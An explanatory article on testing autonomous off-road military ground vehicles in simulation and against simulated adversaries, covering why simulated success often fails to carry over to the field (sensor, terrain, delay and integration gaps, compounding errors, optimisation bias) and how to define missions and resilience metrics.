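# Testing autonomous ground vehicles against simulated adversaries, and how well the results predict field performance

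## Autonomous ground vehicles, simulators and simulated opponents

An autonomous ground vehicle is a land vehicle that senses its surroundings, plans its route and drives without a person steering it. Armies want such vehicles for scouting and for supply runs, including convoys in which a soldier drives the first truck and driverless trucks follow. Much of this work is off-road, in places where an enemy is trying to stop it. Engineers train and test the driving software largely in simulation, where it drives a simulated vehicle across simulated terrain. Tests may also include a simulated enemy. Each run costs little and puts nobody at risk, but some of what works in a simulator fails on real ground or against a real opponent, and it is hard to predict which.

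### From laser scan to steering command

The autonomy stack is all the software that drives the vehicle. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *From Abstraction to Reality*, divide its work into perception, planning and control. Perception is sensing and interpreting the surroundings, planning is choosing a course of action, such as a route, and control is carrying it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. They call the stack a system of systems because its performance depends on how the parts work together as well as on each part alone. For example, a good planner can still send the vehicle into a tree if its map is wrong.

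*AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes one real vehicle in enough detail to trace a single decision through it, such as what to do when a tree stands in its way. A team from the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory developed the truck, a one-fifth-scale off-road model that weighs 11 to 13 kg and drives at 6 to 10 metres per second with all its computing on board.

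The truck's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, scans the scene ten times a second. Each scan produces a cloud of points, some of them on the trunk. The software estimates the truck's position and orientation about 200 times a second by comparing successive scans and adding readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It also turns the points into an elevation map of the nearby ground. A neural network labels surfaces and vegetation in the camera images 24 times a second, and the software uses depth readings to place those labels on an overhead map.

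The planner then generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle commands. It uses a mathematical model of the truck to predict where each would lead over the next two seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds, which takes 60,000 predictions per decision. The planner scores the candidates, rules out those that hit the tree and derives a command from the best of the rest. The computer sends this command by cable to the steering and the motor. The cycle repeats 50 times a second with a simple model of the truck and 30 times a second with a more complex learned model.

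At 10 metres per second, the truck travels 20 centimetres between commands, even at the faster rate, and 1 metre between lidar scans. Every command therefore uses slightly outdated data. When Rana and colleagues corrected for the delay, the truck followed a circular path substantially better.

### Why open country is harder than a road

Off-road driving systems have no lanes or hard surface to rely on, and they have more kinds of things to avoid than they would on a road. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the field-test programme *RACER* to develop software that drives off-road at least as fast as a human driver. The agency attributes the slow progress of military vehicles to the complexity of the terrain combined with the need to cross it at speed.

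Dirt and vegetation alter how much a vehicle's tyres slip, and rocks and ruts shift the load between its wheels, so it brakes or turns differently from what its planner predicted. The line between ground and obstacle is not always clear. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deep wheel ruts, which are part of the surface but can also help to roll a vehicle over. Driving slowly does not always help, because a vehicle may be able to climb a steep hill of loose soil only by approaching it at speed, and the ground at its foot may be rough.

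Vegetation is a different problem because, according to Goodin et al. (2018), lidar often fails to distinguish plants that a vehicle can drive through from solid obstacles. Software that treats all vegetation as solid will soon leave the vehicle without a route, but treating it all as passable will eventually lead to a collision with something like a stump. Which plants count as obstacles also depends on the vehicle. *Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor course for off-road vehicles, defines an obstacle as anything a particular vehicle cannot get through, including dense shrubs if they tangle its wheels or damage its sensors.

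Ditches are hard to detect because a sensor mounted on the vehicle looks across them, and the near ground hides the drop. The robots in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) have to approach an edge slowly and from a suitable angle before their sensors can distinguish a drivable ramp from a fatal drop. Even when a ditch is visible, whether it blocks the way can depend on the vehicle's speed. In the field tests of *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a ditch and a tall metal fence lay between a vehicle and its goal. A planner that ignored speed took a long detour around both. The new planner could treat the ditch as something to jump, but when the researchers set it up for a slow vehicle, it went around the ditch.

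### What a simulator computes

A simulator leaves the stack in place and replaces what surrounds it: the vehicle's body, its sensors and the world. It advances in short time steps. Let *x* stand for the state of the vehicle (position, speed, tilt and so on), *u* for the latest command from the stack, *e* for everything else in the scene, and *y* for the sensor readings. One step is then

*x*(next) = *f*(*x*, *u*, *e*)

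*y*(next) = *h*(*x*(next), *e*(next))

where *f* is the vehicle model and *h* the set of sensor models. The stack turns the new readings into a new command, and the next step begins. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, call such a test closed-loop, because the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next. Playing a recorded drive to the stack is a weaker test, since the recording runs on unchanged whatever the stack commands.

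The vehicle model can be crude or elaborate. The default one in *MAVS*, Mississippi State University's simulator for off-road vehicles, treats both suspension and tyres as springs with dampers, according to the university's *A Simulator for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. The simulator in *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) holds the stack's command constant during each step, solves the equations of motion, and computes sensor measurements from the new state. It publishes these in the same format as the real car's sensors, so the stack can run without changes.

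At each step, a MAVS user can also move the "actors", meaning anything mobile, and advance the dust clouds they raise. The camera, lidar and radar models then produce new readings from the vehicle's new position. Users can set rain, haze and cloud cover, with typical rain rates of up to 25 millimetres an hour. Opponents fit into the same scheme, with enemy vehicles and roadblocks as actors in *e* and jammers corrupting *y*.

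Every simulator leaves something out, depending on its purpose. Baxter and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the US Army's vehicle research centre, wanted to know which of two planners rolled a vehicle over less often. At each step, the planner computes a steering command from the vehicle's state, and the simulator then advances the vehicle's motion by 40 milliseconds. The simulator models the drivetrain, tyres and suspension in detail, on terrain the team reconstructed from drone photographs of an off-road park. It computes no lidar scans or camera images, and instead gives the planner the vehicle's exact state and a finished map. Simulated time stops while the planner computes, so commands are never late. If the vehicle hits a tree, the program logs the collision and the vehicle continues through the tree.

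Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the physics, sensor data or behaviour that matters for a given question. The Michigan simulator has high fidelity for rollovers and none for perception. The planner also ran faster in simulation, where it made 25 decisions a second, than in the real vehicle, where the new planner made about 8.5 on an older laptop.

### Software tests, hardware tests and live tests

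In a software-in-the-loop test, the stack runs on any convenient computer and the simulator supplies everything else. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real hardware, typically the vehicle's own computer, to the simulator. In a live test, the real vehicle drives over real ground. The same stack can be used in all three kinds of test. Rana and colleagues, for example, switch theirs between several simulators and the truck with a single setting.

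Running the tests on the vehicle's own computer accounts for that computer's speed and limits, but some faults still appear only in the field. On AlphaTruck, hot weather slowed the graphics processor enough to cause navigation failures, which runs on an air-conditioned workstation would not have shown.

*Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center uses a hardware-connected laboratory to test the software of a heavy supply truck that follows a human-driven leader. The autonomy software runs on copies of the truck's computers, and a program built on a commercial game engine feeds it simulated lidar data and positions. Testers can deliberately corrupt a chosen share of the lidar points or drop every radio message from the leader. Losing the messages brings the follower to a brief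 but complete stop. Bergin and colleagues present these as faults rather than attacks, but a jammer could cause the same loss of messages.

The centre also has a treadmill for military vehicles. In December 2021 its engineers put a real truck on it, switched off the truck's sensors and fed it simulated readings instead. A person drove a virtual lead truck around a digital copy of a test track, and the real truck followed, its wheels turning on the belts. When the engineers then put a virtual deer in its path, the real truck stopped.

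That test used a real engine, brakes and computer, but a simulated road and deer. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this arrangement vehicle-in-the-loop, and they warn that none of the "in-the-loop" labels specifies exactly which components are real. They prefer to ask that question separately for the road and weather, the other actors, the sensing, the estimate of position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software. This is useful in military tests, where it may be unclear from a report of "hardware-in-the-loop" results whether the mud was real or simulated.

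### Two meanings of "simulated adversary"

"Simulated opponent" can mean an opponent that exists only in software, or soldiers or vehicles that play the enemy in a live exercise. The phrase is ambiguous because the military uses "simulation" more broadly than engineers do.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sorts simulations into live, virtual and constructive. In a live simulation, people operate real equipment in a real environment. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. A constructive simulation consists of "entirely simulated forces", though people usually give those forces their orders. An exercise with real tanks counts as a simulation because no enemy forces take part, according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site drawing on the department's modelling glossary.

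An adversary model is whatever part of a test represents the opponent, whether a fixed script, a search procedure, a learned agent or a group of people. An opposing force is a live adversary model, made up of troops or vehicles that play the enemy in an exercise. A scripted opponent can repeat the same ambush ten thousand times, but it cannot do anything outside its script. An opposing force can improvise, and it operates in real dust and radio interference. However, its members get tired, follow safety rules that an enemy would ignore, and cannot be reset to repeat an ambush with only one detail changed.

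### Why simulate, and what a pass is worth

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is cost. A full-size off-road research vehicle with its sensors and software can cost around $150,000, according to Rana and colleagues, so finding its limits by crashing it is expensive. Bergin and colleagues cite a study of an earlier system in which it took eight to ten weeks of live track testing to find certain information. They estimate that simulation could have found it in two and a half hours, at one fiftieth of the cost, and saved 3,200 gallons of fuel. The estimate comes from people who built the simulation, and because the project cost about $16 million, the saving depends on using it often. Time was a more pressing problem than cost for the Army's testers, who were receiving autonomous vehicles only weeks before soldiers were due to take part in demonstrations with them.

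Danger also limits physical testing. Baxter and colleagues ran 9,900 simulated trials at speeds from 5 to 10 metres per second, but only 48 physical ones, at 4 to 5.5 metres per second with a safety driver aboard. They also kept the real vehicle off the harder route and did not let it attempt the descent. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that 8,100 of the simulated trials took place at speeds that nobody tried on the real hill, including the fastest trials, where both planners tended to fail most.

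Some events are also too rare to wait for. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car matches human drivers' fatality rate, and a change to the software can require new evidence. Enemy action is even rarer on a test range, and testers cannot arrange for the real enemy to take part.

The Department of Defense recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against overreliance on its results. The difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs in the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap, and it can cause two kinds of error. A false pass is a scenario that the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in the field. A false alarm is the reverse, and it wastes money because engineers try to repair a fault that exists only in the simulator.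 False passes are more dangerous because they can send a vehicle into combat with a weakness that its testers believe they have ruled out.

Suppose a scouting vehicle reaches its observation point in simulation even though an opponent blocks its track and jams its satellite navigation. For this result to predict field performance, two things would have to be true. First, the real vehicle would have to cope with the same roadblock and jamming as well as the simulated one did. This depends on tyres, sensors and software, and engineers can investigate it by running the same scenario in simulation and in the field. Second, the real opponent would have to do something that the test covered. Simulating the terrain more accurately does not address this second condition, because an enemy who has watched the vehicle for a week may leave the track open and dig a ditch instead.

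## Why vehicles that succeed in simulation fail in the field

Between early April and late May 2026, engineers in Zurich sent a two-wheeled robot down a mountain-bike trail 79 times. Its driving policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings and a map of the ground into motor commands, was trained entirely in simulation, on 46 kilometres of computer-generated trail. On simulated trails, the robot survived 91 to 99% of runs, depending on the difficulty. On the real trail, the median run covered about 74 metres, and the team needed six runs to cover the whole trail. The figures are not directly comparable because each simulated trail was only 36 metres long, but the failures on the real trail are unusually well documented.

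Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, sorted 67 failed runs by cause. In 23 the robot left the trail, and in 20 it slipped on dry gravel and could not recover. In 14 it hit something thin, such as a root or a narrow trunk. In the remaining 10 its map of the path ahead was wrong, mostly because of vegetation. They conclude that the robot's perception limited it more than its handling did. But thin obstacles and bad maps account for only 24 of the 67 failures, so the conclusion depends partly on treating slippery gravel as something the robot failed to see. Slipping is also more serious for a bicycle, which falls over where a truck would only slide.

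Noorani and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into perception, planning and control transfer, meaning how well each function carries over from simulation to the real world. One failure can belong under more than one heading, as the gravel example shows. Delays and clashes between modules can affect all three.

### Sensor data that is too clean

A simple lidar simulator traces each laser beam to the first surface it meets and reports the exact distance. A real beam may hit dust on the way, or reach a dark surface that reflects too little light for the sensor to detect. *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drone that learned to fly with simulated lidar and could not always avoid thin obstacles in the real world. The researchers suspect the cause was their simulator, which left out the invalid measurements that the real sensor produces. A branch that appears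 in every simulated scan may appear in only some of the real ones.

*Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey et al., 2026) reports that dust interfered with the lidar on a large dump truck running software adapted from public-road use. One laser pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a dust cloud and from the ground behind it. Nearby dust dominated the scan when the lidar reported only the strongest echo, but switching to the farthest echo made the ground and the objects behind the dust much easier to make out. A simulator that computes one echo per beam would produce the same scan with either setting, so testers using it would not learn that the setting matters.

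Real sensors also develop physical faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists many, including vibration and loosened mounts that change a sensor's angle, and water that gets into the housing and short-circuits it. If a lidar tilts by one degree and the software does not correct for it, ground 20 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres too high or too low, which is enough to create a false obstacle or hide a real one. Driving fast can also smear sensor readings. Rana and colleagues found that above about 10 metres per second, this smearing made their truck's estimate of its own motion less accurate.

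Vegetation misled the Zurich robot because its map divided the ground into 10-centimetre squares and stored the greatest height measured in each. Trees and dense bushes therefore appeared on it as solid walls across the path. Tall grass was recorded at its full height, although the robot could have driven through it, and the resulting maps did not resemble those the policy had trained on. Roots and thin trunks caused the opposite problem, because they were too small to appear in the height readings the policy received.

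The position of the sensors on the vehicle also matters. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a long field run in which people had to intervene eight times. Two of the interventions involved small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars of its mount. A simulator that places an ideal lidar above the vehicle, without modeling the mount, does not reproduce this lidar blind spot.

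### Tyres, soil and slopes

The simplest vehicle models, called kinematic models, compute a vehicle's path from its speed and steering angle and ignore the forces involved. According to *Verti-Arena*, these models are not enough off-road.

Friction alone can produce a false pass. On level ground, a vehicle can hold a turn of radius *r* only up to the speed

*v* = √(*μgr*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and ground. Suppose a simulator sets *μ* to 0.6, but the real gravel provides only 0.4. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, the limit is 7.7 metres per second in simulation and 6.3 on the ground. A planner that takes the bend at 7 metres per second will pass in simulation and slide in the field, however many times the testers repeat the simulated run.

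Training with a range of friction values helps, but in Zurich the robot still slipped in tight corners and on descents that sloped sideways, even though Jenelten and colleagues had chosen conservative values. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* reports eight interventions, five of them caused by wet ground, where the wheels slipped even when the software gave cautious commands. The researchers blame the vehicle's standard tyres. Better planning could at most have kept the vehicle off the wet ground.

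Soft soil is harder to simulate than gravel because it deforms under the wheel. Engineers often use the Bekker model, which relates the pressure under a wheel to how deep the wheel sinks. The model's constants vary between soils and are unknown on unfamiliar ground. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (Naik, Sreenivas and Norris, 2025) includes this uncertainty in the calculation. If the risk of exceeding a safety limit is too high, the monitor slows the vehicle, keeps it farther from soft ground or stops it on firmer soil. The researchers tested the monitor in simulation, on soils from loam to sand, and checked the soil model only with a static load on a bench, so the sim-to-real gap applies to their results too.

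Otsuki and colleagues point out that a dump truck's load changes both its mass and its centre of gravity. A supply truck's load does the same, so a simulation of the empty truck may poorly predict how the full one behaves on a slope.

### A world more predictable than the real one

Noorani and colleagues warn that virtual scenarios are often more predictable than real ones, which leads to overconfident decisions. A planner chooses between routes by predicting how each will turn out. If simulated paths always have clear edges and simulated obstacles are always plainly present or absent, the planner never has to choose between routes whose edges or obstacles are uncertain.

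The Zurich robot's training trails, for example, never forked. At a real fork, the policy had no way to choose a route and usually took the path that needed the least steering. This was harmless when both paths were rideable. But the software that labelled the camera images occasionally showed a fork that did not exist, usually for only one or two frames, and Jenelten and colleagues warn that such errors can send the robot onto ground it cannot cross.

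Uncertainty can also build up along a route. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a test of a small off-road vehicle on a 563-metre route with hills, shrubs and tall grass, where much of its map remained uncertain. When it drove without help from a drone, people had to intervene ten times. The planner in the Michigan rollover simulations did not have to handle this kind of uncertainty.

Even a correct map goes out of date. On a construction site, excavation and dumping change the ground continuously. In Zurich, the vegetation changed so much over the season that the team had to record new footage and retrain part of its perception software.

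Simulation-trained software can work in the field when the two settings are similar. *TADPO* (2026) trained a driving policy in a simulated forest with traffic barrels as obstacles, then ran it on a 2-ton off-road vehicle in a real forest near Pittsburgh, with similar barrels and no further training on real data (zero-shot transfer). The researchers had to modify the sensor inputs because the real vehicle could not easily build the detailed overhead map available in simulation. The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose both the forest and the barrels, whereas a military vehicle may have to cross ground that its developers have never seen.

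### Delays and computing load

A real vehicle keeps moving while its planner computes, and the planner shares the computer with perception and other software. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) reports that a planner predicting 825 possible motions took 28.3 milliseconds when it ran alone, but 82 milliseconds when all the other software was running. A simpler version slowed from 12.9 to 40 milliseconds.

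At 10 metres per second, the vehicle travels 28 centimetres in the shorter planning time of 28 milliseconds and 82 centimetres in the longer one of 82 milliseconds. At the slower speed, the planner could still make ten decisions a second, but it had only 18 milliseconds left per decision to consider more motions or look further ahead. A test of the planner on its own would have shown 72 milliseconds to spare.

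Delays also occur between a command and its effect. The dump truck's hydraulics respond more slowly and less predictably than a road vehicle's steering and brakes. *Fail2Progress* (2025), which concerns robots that handle objects, lists delay among the features of real robots that simulators often model incompletely. If a steering correction takes effect after the vehicle has moved on, the software may correct too far, then correct again in the other direction.

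Delay matters more when the vehicle cannot see far ahead. The Zurich policy received terrain heights for only about 3 metres in front of the robot, or 0.6 seconds of travel at 5 metres per second. If processing had taken 0.2 seconds, a third of that time would have passed before the robot could react.

### Faults that appear only when modules interact

At high speed, the Zurich robot leaned its upper body back to keep its balance. This also tilted its lidar upwards, so fewer laser beams hit the ground and the mapping software had to fill larger gaps by guesswork. Leaning back was good control, and the mapping software worked as well as the data allowed, but together they produced a worse map just when the robot had the least time to react. The fault was unlikely to show up in training, where the policy received its map directly from the simulated terrain.

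The order in which modules run can also matter. Otsuki and colleagues wanted to remove dust from their lidar data by discarding weak echoes. But some of those echoes came from ground behind the dust, and removing them too early would have destabilised the software's estimate of the ground's position. They had to mark the weak echoes, estimate the ground, and only then remove the marked points that were not part of it. Testing the dust filter alone would not have revealed the problem.

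*Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a crash caused by a software fault in a full-size autonomous race car. The software that passes messages between the car's modules froze intermittently, which delayed a regular counter signal to the low-level controller and put the car into emergency mode. In that mode, the car braked and held its last steering command. This response may be sensible on a straight, but the car was leaving a bend and still needed active steering, so it crashed. Off-road vehicles use similar message-passing software, and a simulation in which every message arrives on time would not have exposed the fault.

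Jenelten and colleagues recommend testing control and perception separately before combining them, so that engineers can trace a failure to its source. This helps find faults within a module, but the combined system still needs its own tests.

### How small errors compound

A simulator that is nearly right at every step may still be badly wrong about a whole mission. Suppose that, in every state, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most *e*. This distance is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of any one event. If the simulator gives the vehicle a 2% chance of getting stuck at the next step and the real chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.03.

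Now imagine a simulated vehicle and a real one that start in the same state and run the same software. By a standard result in probability, restated in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), one can pair their random outcomes so that the two vehicles stay together at each decision with probability at least 1 − *e*. The chance that they are still together after *H* decisions is then at least (1 − *e*)^*H*. As long as they stay together, they succeed or fail together, so their overall chances of success can differ by at most

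1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*

With *e* = 0.0005 and *H* = 1,000, this comes to 0.39. A vehicle that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs might therefore succeed in only 51% of real ones. A mission of 1,000 decisions lasts only 20 seconds at 50 decisions a second, the faster rate of Rana and colleagues' truck.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same compounding rule and shows why it improves on adding up the errors. Addition would give 0.5 in this example, and for a long enough mission it would give an impossible difference of more than 1. The paper also constructs a case that reaches its bound, with one good state and one bad state. In one version of the world, the system always stays in the good state. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into the bad state.

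This is a worst case because every error makes things worse and none can be undone. In much of driving, the vehicle can recover from errors. If a gust or a rut pushes it 10 centimetres to the left, the software can steer it back at the next decision, and a later error may push it to the right anyway. Rollovers, collisions and sinking into a bog are closer to the worst case because the vehicle cannot undo them.

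The formula is difficult to use as a forecast for another reason. The limit *e* has to hold in every state the vehicle might reach, so an average error of 0.0005 is not enough if the simulator is badly wrong about wet clay. Total variation distance also ignores the size of a physical error. If a simulator predicts one exact position and the vehicle ends up one millimetre away, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. Engineers would therefore have to define broader states, such as "on the track" or "stuck", and estimate the probabilities of moving between them. The formula is most useful as a warning that good predictions over one second do not guarantee good predictions over ten minutes.

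### Optimisation bias

Errors in a simulator can make a vehicle's results too good or too bad, but training and tuning bias the results upward. Engineers keep the software that scores best in the simulator, and a high score may come from good driving or from an error that happens to favour that software.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea into robotics from the mathematics of optimisation, where researchers had studied it since the 1990s. They call it simulation optimisation bias. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a controller and *J*(*θ*) for its true average score over all the conditions it might meet. Engineers cannot calculate *J*, so they estimate it by averaging the scores from *n* simulated worlds, written *Ĵₙ*(*θ*). The bias is

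E[max *Ĵₙ*(*θ*)] − max *J*(*θ*) ≥ 0

where E means the average over different random draws of the *n* worlds, and each maximum is over all possible settings.

The bias cannot be negative. In any draw of simulated worlds, the winning settings score at least as well as the truly best settings, because otherwise they would not have won. On average, therefore, the winning score is at least as high as the true best score, and it is higher whenever luck affects which settings win.

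Suppose engineers compare ten versions of a planner, each with a true success rate of 80%, by testing each version on 50 different simulated missions. On average, the highest-scoring version will succeed in about 88% of its tests, although it is no better than the others. Reporting that score would overstate the planner's performance by about eight percentage points. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of missions would remove this error.

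Using more simulated worlds also reduces the effect of chance in which worlds are sampled. This is one reason engineers use domain randomisation, varying properties such as mass, friction and delay from run to run. However, the proof covers only this sampling error, and it applies only if the real world falls within the same range of conditions as the simulated ones. If none of the simulated worlds contains tall grass, running another thousand will not help. Testing on new simulated missions will not reveal the problem either, because they also lack tall grass.

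Optimising a policy in a flawed simulator can produce results that are unlikely to carry over to the field. In one experiment, the Zurich team trained a separate policy on a digital copy of the trail, with a reward for higher speed. In simulation it averaged 9.8 metres per second on the upper section, although the real robot's limit on flat indoor ground was 8. It also seemed to remember critical turns, probably from nearby landmarks. The copy lacked vegetation and many of the trail's small rocks and roots, so Jenelten and colleagues expected the policy to fail on the real trail and did not try it there.

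The problem also affects the choice between finished policies. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) examines walking software for a humanoid robot. Late in training, the simulated score levels off but keeps fluctuating, which leaves engineers with many candidates that score about equally well. The simulated score did not reliably predict which of them would walk best in the laboratory. The same bias can arise without machine learning, for example if engineers adjust a planner by hand until it passes a fixed set of simulated tests.

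### What an opponent adds

In 2016, US Army engineers tested a modified Jeep at the Woomera test range in South Australia, while other engineers controlled it by satellite from Michigan. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) reports that they planned to measure how well the system worked under normal conditions, then let an Australian team attack it in later trials. The Jeep's own route-finding worked well, and it reached useful speeds with little human help.

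The delay in direct remote driving was about one second, and earlier tests and simulation studies had shown that even 100 to 300 milliseconds made a remote driver much less effective. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels 10 metres in that one second before the driver's reaction can have any effect. The programme's leader, David Conger, concluded that the vehicle had to do at least some of the driving itself. Its sensors detected rocks and trees accurately but had great difficulty detecting ditches and potholes from far enough away to stop.

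The Army later planned to use the same driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, in a robotic combat vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes difficulties in developing the software and reports that the Army planned to stop work on the vehicle. After a wider assessment of off-road software in 2024, Major General Glenn Dean said that industry was "nowhere near where people think", according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025). Even these off-road tests took place on trails and unimproved roads. The technology has since advanced, and DARPA reports higher speeds and greater safety from its RACER programme, which held its final experiment at the Army's National Training Center in California.

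Nobody at Woomera had dug the ditches to stop the Jeep, but an enemy could dig ditches for that purpose, which changes how much a simulator's errors matter. Suppose a scouting vehicle detects grass-covered ditches in simulation but drives into them in the field. If it meets such a ditch by chance on one mission in 100, the error lowers its mission success rate by at most one percentage point. If an opponent learns of the weakness and digs a ditch across its route on half of all missions, the same error can lower the rate by 50 points, even though the simulator is no less accurate than before.

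The compounding formula is of little use here. It applies when the probabilities of what happens next follow fixed rules and depend only on the vehicle's current state and command. An opponent who learns and changes tactics does not meet these conditions. Testers could define the state to include the opponent's knowledge and plans, but then the simulated opponent would have to behave almost exactly like the real one for the formula to be useful. If the simulated opponent always blocks the track and the real one always digs a ditch, *e* is 1 at that decision, and the formula allows any difference between simulation and reality.

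DARPA acknowledges that it is often impossible to model an adversary precisely in its programme *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, which explores whether many simple simulations can prepare vehicles better than one detailed one. An adversary does not need a precise model of the vehicle to exploit its weaknesses. Seeing the vehicle stop at a bush that a person would have driven through, and then putting more bushes in its way, may be enough.

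Making the simulated opponent more aggressive does not necessarily solve the problem. Khor and Weng found that a policy's performance under adversarial conditions in a simulator did not reliably predict its performance on the real robot. A simulated attacker can use only the weaknesses that exist in the simulator. If simulated grass never hides a ditch, even a very capable attacker will not discover that digging one there would work.

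## Stating what the vehicle must withstand and how it will be scored

A test campaign is a planned series of runs meant to answer one question about a vehicle. Here the question is how resilient the vehicle is, meaning how much of its mission performance it keeps under attack or damage and how fast it recovers. Before running any simulations, the testers write a statement of the mission, the conditions, the adversary's abilities and the decision that the results will inform. If they write it after they have results, they can usually find some definition of success that the vehicle meets. From the statement they derive scenarios, each of which is a fully specified test that fixes the terrain, the weather, the mission, the state of the vehicle and what the adversary does.

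A hypothetical scouting vehicle has to drive 12 km across country to an observation point. It normally drives at 4 metres per second, so the trip takes 50 minutes without delays. The mission succeeds if the vehicle arrives within 90 minutes, without human help and without being spotted by an enemy observer. Some simulated runs have no adversary. In the others, observers watch parts of the route and a jammer cuts off satellite navigation at times. The vehicle succeeds in 92% of runs without an adversary and 69% of runs with one.

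### How a test becomes too easy

A mission is too easy if its definition leaves out something the commander needs. Without the 90-minute limit, the hypothetical vehicle could succeed by waiting in a wood until the jamming stopped. Without the rule about observers, it could succeed even if it drove straight past them.

A test can be too easy because a condition is too mild, as when all the ground is dry, or because hard conditions make up too few of the runs. If 95 runs in 100 take place in daylight, a vehicle that fails every time at night can still score 95%. Testers can avoid this by stating how often they expect each condition to occur and by reporting results for the hard ones separately.

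The opponent is harder to specify. If the enemy can jam satellite navigation, the statement must specify for how long, because a vehicle without satellites has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows as it drives. Suppose the error is 2% of the distance driven. After 30 seconds of jamming, the invented vehicle has driven 120 metres and its estimate is off by 2.4 metres, so it may still be on the track. After 20 minutes, the estimate is off by 96 metres. The statement must also specify the opponent's equipment and numbers, what it knows about the vehicle, and whether it can change tactics after watching a few runs. The opponent's capabilities need upper limits, because an enemy that can mine every track will defeat every vehicle, and the test will not separate good vehicles from bad ones. Choosing whether a script, a search procedure or people play this opponent is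 a separate decision.

The intended use determines how accurate the simulation has to be. A simulator used to choose between two planners only has to rank them correctly, but one used to forecast a 69% success rate has to get the rate itself right. The Michigan rollover simulator could help engineers choose between planners on rollover risk, but it could not support any claim about perception. If the stated use is as vague as "to support development", people may later use results from a crude simulator as evidence for sending the vehicle into combat.

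### Five measures and what they hide

The simplest measure is the mission success rate:

*S* = successful runs / all runs

A success rate treats a vehicle that arrives one minute late the same as one that the enemy captures. It also depends on which runs the testers count. If a vehicle succeeds in 69 of 100 runs under attack and the testers discard ten of the failures as equipment faults, its success rate rises to 77%.

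Field teams often count how many times a person has to take over:

*I* = interventions / kilometres driven

The small off-road vehicle that drove without a drone's help needed about 18 interventions per kilometre. Including easy kilometres lowers this figure, and a nervous safety driver raises it. A simulated vehicle has no safety driver, so testers need a rule for when to count an intervention, such as whenever the vehicle has been stationary for 60 seconds. They should apply the same rule in the field. In war there may be nobody to intervene, because the jamming that disrupts the vehicle may also cut its radio link, so any human help counts as a failure in the invented mission.

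Retained performance compares success with and without an attack:

*R* = *S*(attack) / *S*(no attack) = 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75

The invented vehicle succeeds in 92% of runs without attack and 69% with attack, so it retains 0.75 of its normal success rate. This ratio doesn't show how well the vehicle performs without attack. A much worse vehicle that succeeds in 40% of runs without attack and 36% with attack retains 0.90. The ratio also doesn't show differences between attacks. Suppose half of the attacked runs used one tactic and half another, and the invented vehicle succeeded in 90% of the first group and 48% of the second. The average is still 69%, but an opponent who discovers that the second tactic works better will use it every time, and retained performance then drops to 0.48 / 0.92, or 0.52. Testers should therefore report the success rates with and without attack, and the result for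 the worst attack as well as the average.

None of these measures includes time. The time to recover is

*T* = *t*(recovered) − *t*(hit)

where *t*(hit) is when the attack starts to reduce performance, and *t*(recovered) is when performance returns to a stated level, such as 90% of normal, and stays there. Without the last condition, a vehicle that keeps stopping and starting would recover many times over. The usual trap is the run with no recovery at all. If nine vehicles recover in one minute each and the tenth drives into a river, the average recovery time of those that recovered is one minute. "Nine in ten recovered within a minute" is a better summary, because it keeps the tenth vehicle in the count.

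The fifth measure combines the depth of the loss with its length. Plot performance against time, and an attack appears as a dip. The area lost is the area between the normal level *P*₀ and the actual level *P*:

*L* = ∫ [*P*₀(*t*) − *P*(*t*)] d*t*

with the integral running from the start of the attack to the end of a chosen period. If *P* is the invented vehicle's progress along its route in metres per second, *L* is the distance in metres by which it has fallen behind. Speed alone would be a poor choice for *P*, since a lost vehicle can drive fast in the wrong direction.

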